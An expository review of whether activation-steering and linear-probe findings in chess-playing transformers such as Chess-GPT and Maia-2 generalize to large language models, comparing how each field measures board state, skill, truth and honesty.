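# Whether steering results from chess-trained transformers generalize to large language models

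## What was done to the chess models, and what would it mean for the results to generalize?

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers use it on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to increase or decrease traits such as flattery or refusal. They have also used it on much smaller networks trained on board games, where results are easier to grade because a move is legal or illegal and a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained such a network on records of human chess games, found that it contained a representation of the board that could be decoded and an estimate of the players' strength, and changed its play by editing each. Whether large language models respond to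 the same treatment is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as the same treatment.

### Inside a transformer

Both kinds of network are transformers, which process sequences of tokens. In a chatbot, a token is a word or part of one, while in Karvonen's chess network it is a single character of a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Each network is trained to predict the next token. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the sequence so far, and an optimizer adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The training procedure doesn't include the rules of chess. If the network learns to follow them, it does so because the moves in the game records are legal.

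The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Karvonen's network). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small sub-network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

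x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input, so activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer carries through to all later layers, mixed with the network's own contributions.

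A *game transformer* is a transformer trained only on the records or positions of a board game. A *general language model* is a transformer trained on a broad range of text, usually with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Reading and editing activations

Researchers train probes to find out what a network represents. A linear probe classifies an activation using only weighted sums of its numbers. Karvonen trained one for each of the 64 squares. Each probe multiplies the activation's 512 numbers by a 512 × 13 matrix, with one column for each thing a square can hold (six kinds of piece for each side, or nothing), and converts the 13 scores into probabilities. A probe this simple can hardly work out the position itself. Karvonen's probes correctly identified the contents of squares more than 99% of the time in games they had not been trained on, so the network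 must already encode that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The usual control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. In this case, that probe still got about three squares in four right.

A good probe proves that information is present. It leaves open whether the network uses it, since the information might be a by-product with no effect on the next move. Editing settles that. Each column of the probe's matrix is also a direction in the space of activations, for instance "my pawn on c2", and one can push an activation along it:

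x′ = x + αv

x is the original activation, v is a fixed direction (the steering vector), and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the change. In a board-state edit, Karvonen subtracted the "my pawn on c2" direction without changing the written game record. The network's next moves were then mostly legal on a board without that pawn.

The direction need not come from a probe. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that shows some behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, takes the difference between the two activations at the answer letter and averages it over all N pairs:

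v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

The two prompts differ only in the letter, so subtraction cancels out the effects of the rest of the question. Karvonen used the same arithmetic for the skill vector. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, taken between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. But these games do not come in matched pairs. Strong and weak players may reach different kinds of position by turn 25, and any such difference ends up in the vector along with skill.

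Three settings govern an edit.

The first is α. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the network breaks down. Karvonen's network produced illegal moves and random characters, and Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because the quality of the text fell. The size of the push also depends on the length of v, so raw multipliers from different papers can't be meaningfully compared. For example, Karvonen's best α for strengthening the larger network was 0.1 with the averaged vector and 2.5 with a probe direction that he had first scaled to a standard length.

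The choice of layer matters at least as much. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his smaller network, the success rate of board edits ranged from about 8% at the worst layer to about 86% at the best, which was just past the middle. The loose explanation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) is that each layer works at its own level of abstraction, and steering works best at the layer whose level matches the concept. Tan and Chanin's group and Panickssery's group both searched all the layers and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. Karvonen also found that α should be lower when an edit covers several layers at once.

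Steering experiments differ in the token positions at which they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues added theirs only at the last position. Karvonen added the skill vector at every character of the game by building it into a constant that the MLP already adds, so the edit requires no extra computation. Two experiments can therefore use the same formula and both be called "steering" but intervene in quite different amounts.

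### From Othello to chess

This line of work began with Othello, a simpler game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They recovered the board from its activations with a non-linear probe (a small neural network), while linear probes failed on more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes work if they label discs "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", and that adding a single vector edits the model's internal board as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate method.

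These results came from the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games by human players, and it did worse. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network, and even the non-linear probe never got below 9% error. This was a problem for anyone hoping to learn about language models, because their training text also comes from people. Karvonen suspected that the human data set was too small, and moved to chess in 2024 because billions of human games are available online.

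### The chess models

Elo is the standard numerical rating of playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning roughly 75% of the time (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*). Stockfish is the program generally considered the strongest chess engine (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). Researchers use it both as an opponent of adjustable strength and to judge how good a move is.

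*Chess-GPT* is the usual name for Karvonen's two networks, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. He trained both from scratch on 16 million human games from Lichess, a public chess site, written as plain text using 32 characters. More than 99% of their moves are legal. Against Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, the smaller network scored 46% and the larger 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so memorized games cannot account for the play. Of the chess models here, Chess-GPT is the most like a general language model because it reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

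Tang and colleagues built *Maia-2* to predict the move that a human of a given rating would make, mistakes included. It receives the current board and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. An image-style (convolutional) network processes the board, and transformer blocks then combine the result with the ratings. The model has 23.3 million parameters and was trained on 169 million Lichess games. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran steering experiments on it, taking advantage of being able to change only the rating while keeping the board and weights fixed. Monroe and colleagues report that a successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 matches 52.0%.

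Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the transformer that proposes moves in the chess engine *Leela Chess Zero*. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, uses attention in both directions, and gives a probability for every legal move rather than predicting the next item in a sequence. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that its training games come from self-play. A tree search guided by the network picks each move, and the network learns to reproduce how much of the search went to each possible move.

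Leela has never had to predict a human blunder, so it has no obvious use for an estimate of how strong a player is, and a skill vector in Karvonen's sense may have nothing to act on. There is still evidence from Leela that steering works in a strong chess network. Sandmann and colleagues, for example, steered it away from a preference for safe moves in its late layers and recovered winning moves that it had found in earlier layers and then dropped. Neither Leela nor Maia-2 can be used to replicate the discovery of an internal board, because both receive the board as input, while Chess-GPT has to work it out from the moves. The two findings that attract most interest, the editable board and the skill vector, therefore rest on two small networks by one researcher, with Othello-GPT as support for the first and Maia-2 as a related case for the second.

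### Four senses of "generalize"

The claim that a chess result generalizes to language models could mean any of four things. The skill vector illustrates how they differ.

The weakest claim is that *the technique can be applied* to a language model. To try the skill vector, one would collect text by experts and by novices, average the model's activations for each group, subtract the novice average from the expert average, and add the difference to the activations while the model answers questions. Anyone with access to the activations could do this. Karvonen cites the CAA work on Llama 2 as a source of his method, so this kind of steering had already been tried on a language model. This claim means only that the experiment can be run, and it would be true even if adding the vector had no effect.

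The second claim is that *the phenomenon recurs* in language models. Adding Karvonen's vector made Chess-GPT win more often, and subtracting it made the model win less often. Similarly, adding a vector to a language model would have to make it give more correct answers, and subtracting the vector would have to make it give fewer. A model that took on an expert's tone but made the same errors would not qualify, though a careless reader might think it did.

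A further question is whether *the effect is of similar size*. The skill vector raised Chess-GPT's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6, in positions chosen to be unusual. There is no natural way to convert wins against Stockfish into correct answers on an exam. In language models, Tan and colleagues measure how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour over a range of multipliers, fit a straight line to the results, and call its slope steerability. This allows comparisons between behaviours in one model. Between chess and language, about the best comparison available is the share of the gap between weak and strong performance that the vector closes in each case.

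The most demanding claim is that *the mechanism is the same*. Karvonen hypothesizes that Chess-GPT works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the last layers. If a language model shared this mechanism, it would estimate how competent the writer of a text is and choose its answers to fit, and a steering vector would work by shifting that estimate. But a vector could also improve answers in another way, such as by making the model work through a problem at greater length, and the scores might be identical. Jiao and colleagues state that their results on Maia-2 do not establish that language models use the same mechanism.

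Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats shared function as the minimum for counting mechanisms in two models as the same. He lists further ways their components can correspond: where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight or activation space they occupy. He tested these correspondences on attention heads that attend to the previous token, in small language models that differed only in size and random initialization. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training, but their positions varied considerably. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also treats requiring exactly matching components as too strict, since similar algorithms recur in models whose components differ. By that standard, a language model and Chess-GPT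 share a mechanism if they use the same causal steps, even if their skill estimates are in different layers.

Some of the four claims depend on others. The phenomenon can recur only if the technique can be applied. The claims about size and mechanism both depend on the phenomenon recurring, but not on each other. For example, a language model might estimate its writer's competence just as Chess-GPT does and yet gain almost nothing from the vector, because it already answers as well as it can.

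Sceptics have three reasons to doubt the stronger claims. Chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and Karvonen concedes that it lacks the ambiguity of natural language. The chess models are also small, with 23 to 109 million parameters, while the Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues steered have 7 and 13 billion. Finally, the activations for "pawn here" and "no pawn here" may lie further apart, relative to their spread, than those for a candid answer and a flattering one, which would make chess features unusually easy to separate.

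## What can be measured in chess that cannot be measured in language?

Researchers chose chess for its narrowness, which is also why sceptics doubt the results. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that natural language is so complex that it is hard to tell how accurately a model tracks the situation a text describes. In chess, the list of moves determines the position completely.

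### The true board

Toshniwal and colleagues took advantage of this without using a probe. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. They gave their network the moves of a game plus the starting square of the next move, and looked at which ending square it predicted. If a bishop stands on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has probably failed to track what kind of piece is there, because bishops only move diagonally. If it predicts g2 while a pawn of the same color stands there, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

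Probes benefit in the same way. Karvonen tested his on 10,000 games that neither the network nor the probes had been trained on, and a program produced the correct label for all 64 squares by replaying the moves. For *Playing Dumb*, the study of Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues wrote rules for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a pawn attacks two more valuable pieces at once. The answers depend only on the board, so they stay the same when the researchers change the rating given to Maia-2. This let them measure separately whether the network encodes a threat and whether its move deals with it.

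They chose chess because they consider this separation difficult in language, where a person's proficiency and the knowledge behind it are both hard to define and measure. A language model playing a novice can also answer convincingly as one while using knowledge that a real novice lacks. Interest in chess for this purpose continues with *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games for comparing how well different network architectures keep track of the board.

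### Rules that still apply after an edit

Because the rules are fixed, researchers can also check moves on a board that never occurred. Karvonen finds a piece that the network is about to move, deletes it from a copy of the board and from the network's activations, samples five new moves, and checks whether each is legal on the copy. Suppose he deletes a pawn on c2 while the same side has a queen on d3. Moving the pawn to c3 is legal only on the original board, while moving the queen to c2 is legal only on the edited one. The pattern of legal and illegal moves will therefore differ depending on whether the edit has no effect, works as intended or breaks the network. Many moves are legal on both boards, so even an unedited network scores about 41% on the edited board, and an edit's score should be compared with that baseline.

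Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, value chess because it lets them judge whether an edit is "correct, not merely plausible". Instead of sampling moves, they add up all the probability that the network gives to legal ones:

P(y | B) = Σ y_v, summed over every token v in G_B

Here y is the network's list of probabilities for the next token, B is a board, and G_B is the set of tokens that form part of a legal move on that board. The researchers can calculate the score twice from the same output, once for the original board and once for the edited one. If an edit raises the score on the edited board and lowers it on the original, it has changed which position the network plays from. If it lowers both scores, it has only done damage. Nobody has to read the outputs, so Davis and colleagues could grade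 almost 500,000 edits.

### Playing strength

Lichess records both players' ratings with every game, so Karvonen could train a probe to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050 without asking anyone to assess their play. To test the skill vector, he had the network play 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. With that many games, the sampling error on a win rate near 50% is about ±1.4 percentage points, so a change of two or three points is detectable.

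The absolute rating is less certain. Stockfish's developers rate its lowest level at 1320 Elo when it has 120 seconds per move, which was too slow for tens of thousands of games. Karvonen checked how much time matters by having a version with 0.1 seconds per move play versions with 1 and 10 seconds. It scored 45% against both, so he estimated its rating at about 1300. Comparisons between the steered and unsteered network don't depend on this estimate.

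Engines can also grade single moves. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and a move's centipawn loss is how much worse it leaves the player than the best move would have. Jiao and colleagues convert centipawns (c) into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

W(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

The conversion matters because the effect of the same loss depends on the position. Losing a pawn's worth from a level position reduces the chance of winning from 50% to about 41%, while falling from six pawns ahead to five reduces it from about 90% to 86%. Jiao and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

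Karvonen's scoring counts some uncertain positions as wins. His network can read only 1,023 characters, so he stops each game after 90 turns and awards a win to any side that Stockfish rates more than 100 centipawns ahead. By the Lichess formula, a lead of 100 centipawns gives only a 59% chance of winning. He uses the same rule with and without steering, so it probably adds noise to the comparison rather than favouring either version of the network.

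### How researchers grade steering in language models

The most common test of steering in language models is multiple choice. One question, for example, offers a choice between $1 per correct quiz answer today and $2 per correct answer in a week, and the researcher checks whether steering makes the model favour the letter for the impatient option. The score is exact but covers only one token, so a model may pick the letter for the candid answer and still write flattering paragraphs when asked an open question. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) made this objection to the scoring used by Panickssery's and Tan's groups, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still describes open-ended generation as understudied.

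A conclusion about steering can depend on whether the model chooses from fixed answers or writes its own. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that they could tell from an activation whether steering had worked on a particular multiple-choice question, at least for three of their five behaviours. The same method became inconsistent when the models wrote full answers.

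Researchers usually have a second language model judge full answers. Hundia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. Strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can misclassify as the intended behaviour, such as hallucination, so they kept a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 answers passed a separate fluency check.

Judges also disagree with each other, while two correct programs for checking chess moves never would. In *ORBIT* (2026), two judges from different model families scored the same steered answers. Their scores for the target trait had a correlation of 0.775, so one judge's scores account for about 60% of the variation in the other's. The two judges ranked the steering methods in nearly the same order, so averages are more trustworthy than individual scores.

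Fluency scores are designed not to measure whether an answer is true. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tells its judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence, and *ORBIT* tells its judge to exclude factual correctness. Excluding accuracy makes sense only if another measure covers it.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used software to measure how predictable, repetitive and positive summaries were, and how far they overlapped with a reference summary. Strong steering towards a positive tone sometimes made the models invent happy events not in the source. Braun and colleagues concede that their automatic measures are proxies and can miss subtle inventions of this kind.

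Some language tasks have an answer key. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) used MMLU, a standard exam, to check whether steering had damaged a model's general ability. An exam score is the nearest thing in language to a win rate. But an exam has no equivalent of the labelled chess board, because nobody can list all the facts a model must represent to reach its answer.

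### Honesty, where no engine has the answer

The main experiment by Herbster and colleagues shows how close language researchers can get to ground truth. They tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more honest. In each of 112 test scenarios, they gave the model a role, described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect. They then had the affected user ask about the work. Each scenario came with a written statement of what the model had to disclose, so leaving something out counted as dishonest. Another language model scored each answer against this statement from 0 to 100.

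This works as a test of disclosure. Whether it tests honesty depends on what the model takes to be true, and the written statement can't show that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why, using a scenario from an existing honesty benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene from a story, including descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, even though writing a character who lies isn't lying.

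Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think its belief about its identity had really changed. If so, Gemini was being honest when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

*Did you lie?* (2026) points out that establishing the model's belief separately would be a circular remedy, because showing that a model believes something other than what it said is already a form of lie detection.

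### What exact labels leave open

Chess avoids this problem only for questions about the board. Knowing the true board position doesn't reveal what the network relied on when it chose its move.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, show that a chess network can make moves that are illegal on the board a probe recovers from it. They trained 24 networks, the best of which made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. They then played each network against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, the program provoked an illegal move in a little under 40% of games, and in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. In another attack on the same network, about four in five of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board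 the probe recovered.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes recover has little effect on the network's moves. But their probes read only the last layer, and Karvonen's single-layer edits worked best near the middle of the network, so their result does not contradict his. It still shows that a high rate of legal moves in ordinary games is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

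The more elaborate chess labels are also approximations. Of the 172 concepts in the Maia-2 study, 128 compare the number of attackers and defenders of a piece on a given square, regardless of what the pieces are worth. A pawn attacked by a queen and a rook and defended by another pawn counts as threatened, although taking it with the queen would lose the queen to a pawn. Maia-2 may represent something more useful that usually agrees with the rule. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels describe only the current position, not plans several moves ahead. Centipawn scores are estimates too, because the program that produces them searches to a limited depth.

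Legality can be measured exactly, but it is a low standard. Toshniwal and colleagues call it less stringent than predicting the move actually played, and a network that chose legal moves at random would get a perfect score. Karvonen graded board edits by legality alone, as did Davis and colleagues, though Stockfish could have shown whether the moves were any good on the new board. Balogh and Jelasity note that people rarely play bad moves and never play illegal ones, so training a network to predict the next token in human games does not teach it to tell the two apart. If the network stops predicting a move after an edit, that may be because the move is now illegal or because it is now bad.

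Even a perfect measurement would only show what happened in the chess network. Applying the result to language models requires a reason to think that the two kinds of network work alike. Davis and colleagues argue that their network is an ordinary transformer, and they see nothing specific to chess in how it builds up information over its layers or responds to edits, but they tested this only on chess. Karvonen expects the constrained setting of chess to give insight into how steering vectors work in large language models, but only hopes that the techniques will become practical there.

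Davis and colleagues also identify an obstacle to using their method on language. Researchers have to choose which concept a probe should look for before training it. The rules of chess supply a short list of candidates, but ordinary language has a vast range of plausible concepts.

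## Do language models hold readable variables as chess models hold the board?

Karvonen's probes, one for each square, read almost the whole chessboard correctly. Researchers have also used probes to read variables from general language models, including a city's location, the contents of a box in a story, whether a statement is true and the user's age. These results vary much more, and in some cases a simple program that uses only the words of the prompt does as well as the probe.

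### The board, square by square

Karvonen trained probes on 10,000 games. The best ones classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer network, compared with 74.7% and 75.0% in untrained networks of the same sizes. The untrained baselines are high partly because at least half the squares on any chessboard are empty. F1 scores show the difference more clearly. They combine the share of pieces of a given kind that a probe finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. For every kind of piece, they are above 0.97 in the trained networks and below 0.69 in the untrained ones.

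Pieces that have never moved are also easy to place, so *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) left out empty squares and pieces still in their starting positions. Without them, the F1 score of a linear probe on a chess model fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Accuracy per square is not accuracy per board. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares correct would be:

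0.996^64 ≈ 0.77 (16 layers)

0.991^64 ≈ 0.56 (8 layers)

Karvonen reports no figure for whole boards, but the error rate per square sets a minimum for the share that are perfect. For the 16-layer network, the average board contains 64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 errors, so at least 74% of boards must be perfect. Errors probably aren't independent, since a probe that puts a knight on the wrong square usually gets two squares wrong. If errors always came in pairs, about 87% of boards would be perfect.

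Like Nanda and colleagues with Othello, he labelled pieces "mine" and "yours" according to whose turn it was, so he trained one set of 64 probes on White's moves and another on Black's. If the network represents pieces this way, a single set of probes for "white" and "black" would fail, because a weighted sum can't reverse its reading every turn. A plausible reason for this coding is that it lets the network use the same procedure to choose moves for both sides. Davis and colleagues labelled pieces by color and still report reliable decoding from their own 12-layer chess network, so decoding may not always require labels that depend on whose turn it is.

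Accuracy peaks at layer 6 of 8 in Karvonen's smaller network and at about layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. He found this odd because one might expect a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. In Davis and colleagues' network, accuracy peaks at layers 7 and 8 of 12. We are much more certain that the layers produce the board than we are about how they do it. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) describes the mechanism as unknown and proposes an algorithm for it, based on a GPT-2-style transformer trained on game records.

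Different sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position, roughly as different sentences can express the same meaning. Davis and colleagues found that activations for such sequences were more alike than activations for sequences in general, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest. Part of this similarity may come from shared text, since games that reach the same position often contain the same moves in a different order. But shared text alone would not obviously explain why the effect grows so much with depth.

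Training on a board game does not guarantee such a clear result. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) applied the same method to checkers, using only 22,607 human games. Its plotted accuracies range from about 74% to 88%, even though a checkers probe chooses among only three possible contents for each of 32 squares. The paper describes the result as a hint of a world model.

### The players' skill

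Karvonen also found that probes could estimate a player's skill, which the game record never states. He first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, however, so even a poor guess could not be far off. He therefore switched to classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time in the 16-layer network and 88.6% in the 8-layer one, while probes on untrained networks scored 69.3% and 70.2%.

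Telling the two groups apart is much easier than estimating a rating, because their ratings differ by at least 500 points. Probes on the untrained networks also recover a good part of the answer without any learned understanding of chess. The accuracy of these probes increases in deeper layers, which Karvonen cannot explain. In the trained networks, the skill probe is most accurate at the final layer, while the board probes are most accurate at earlier layers.

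### What the text already reveals

An untrained network is only one possible baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a *floor*, the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input without using the model at all. For text, the description might be a count of short runs of letters and words. Garg also defines a *ceiling*, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input, and calculates how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

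share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's floor is a baseline that predicts each square from who placed a disc there and when, without calculating which discs have since flipped. It gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" scores only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network computes flips. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", the probe scores 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the distance between the floor and perfect accuracy.

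With Karvonen's untrained networks as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, his 16-layer network recovers about 98% of the distance between them for the board and 69% for skill. The skill figure is probably too low, because nobody could identify every player's level from part of one game, so the true ceiling is below 100%. Both figures could also be too high, because a baseline that uses the text of the moves might score higher than an untrained network. For example, "Nf3" means that a knight has moved to f3.

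### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents where places are and when things happened. They fed names into the model and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or a date from the activation at each name's last token. Garg compared their scores with a baseline that used only the spelling of the names. The scores below are R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect.

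| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Release dates of songs, books and films | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

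The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well. The probes do considerably better than spelling alone, except in New York, where names often contain a borough or a number. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), summarizing Gurnee and Tegmark's work, reports that the probes' readings also hold up when the prompt changes.

These probes resemble Karvonen's in design but read a different kind of information. Llama 2 learned the location of Paris during training, and it stays the same in every prompt, whereas Chess-GPT has to compute the knight's position from the moves so far, and the next move may change it.

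### Situations described in a text

A closer test is whether a language model tracks a situation that the prompt sets up. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with stories about seven boxes. Each story lists what each box contains, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". As with a list of chess moves, the text determines the correct state at every point.

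One kind of linear probe trained on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama for programming, predicted which box each object was in. This tested whether the model holds a full record of the situation, as chess models hold the board. For objects mentioned in the story, the probe's accuracy stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. A second kind predicted only whether an object was in the box that the last sentence asks about, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%.

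The researchers also tested the probes at the end of the final instruction, before the question appears, in case the model had already discarded the other boxes by the last word. The probes did worse there. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from the whole text at once when it reaches the question, rather than updating a record as it reads. Removal works through a marker that suppresses the removed object everywhere, not just in the relevant box, and the researchers used this to predict mistakes that the model then made.

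The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with chess. A box story names every object it moves, so the model can look up the answer when needed. Chess-GPT has to predict a legal move on every turn, when any piece might matter, and the notation usually omits the square a piece came from. Keeping the whole board up to date is therefore more useful to Chess-GPT than tracking all seven boxes is to CodeLlama.

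Evidence from studies of spatial descriptions is mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) decoded object positions from synthetic descriptions and reported, based on interventions, that the models use this information. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a weaker signal, with R² peaking at 0.37 to 0.40. It describes the spatial representations as fragmented, dependent on task format, and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

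Probes can read parts of a described situation from these language models, but not a complete and continuously updated record of it, so the similarity to a chess model's board is only loose.

### Whether a statement is true

Researchers have probed language models for the truth of statements more than for any kind of situation a text describes, and their results conflict. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models separate true from false statements along a linear direction. Garg showed that some of their data sets were too easy. A classifier that sees only the wording scores 99% on statements that one number is larger than another.

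Some of the probes transferred to new subjects too well for wording to explain. Probes trained on two sets of number comparisons, one using "larger" and the other "smaller", judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the floor was at chance. But training on "larger" alone and testing on "smaller" gave 7% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Because 7% is far below chance, the probe must have learned something that reverses when the wording does. Training on statements together with their opposites seems to remove much of this problem.

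Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested changes in wording more systematically. They added typos to true and false statements, negated them, put the words in an unusual order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On simple statements in their original form, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.96. Scores fell across ten models and four data sets as the text became less like the models' training data.

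They trained new probes on each altered version, so the drop is not just a failure of old probes on new text. The drop also appeared when they kept only questions the model answered correctly. Some of the loss may still come from the alterations themselves, because a machine translation can change the meaning of a statement and a typo can make a name unrecognizable.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In models further trained on wrong answers, one direction separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). On paraphrased questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, even when the paraphrase only swapped individual words. The direction had evidently captured the phrasing of the original questions.

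*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that truth probes generalize well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 16 models, found that simple true-or-false probes did moderately well in controlled conditions but transferred poorly, apparently because they detected a mixture of truth and features correlated with it.

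According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), if a probe's training examples never separate what is true from what the model was told to answer, the probe can learn either. New examples of the same kind won't reveal which it learned. Researchers have to test it on cases where the two differ, which chess researchers can construct at will.

### Who is writing

The skill probe reads a property of the person behind the text, and several groups have probed chatbots for similar properties. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained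 linear probes on the activation at that sentence's last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

Garg's floor for the same conversations is 92% to 98%, and for education it is slightly higher than the probe's accuracy. Because the invented users' words reveal their attributes, the probe's accuracies can't establish that Llama 2 represents its users, though this doesn't prove that it has no such representation.

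The estimates are less accurate for real people. When 19 volunteers used Chen and colleagues' dashboard, which displays the model's estimates about the user during a conversation, average accuracy across age, gender and education reached 78% after six turns. Over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

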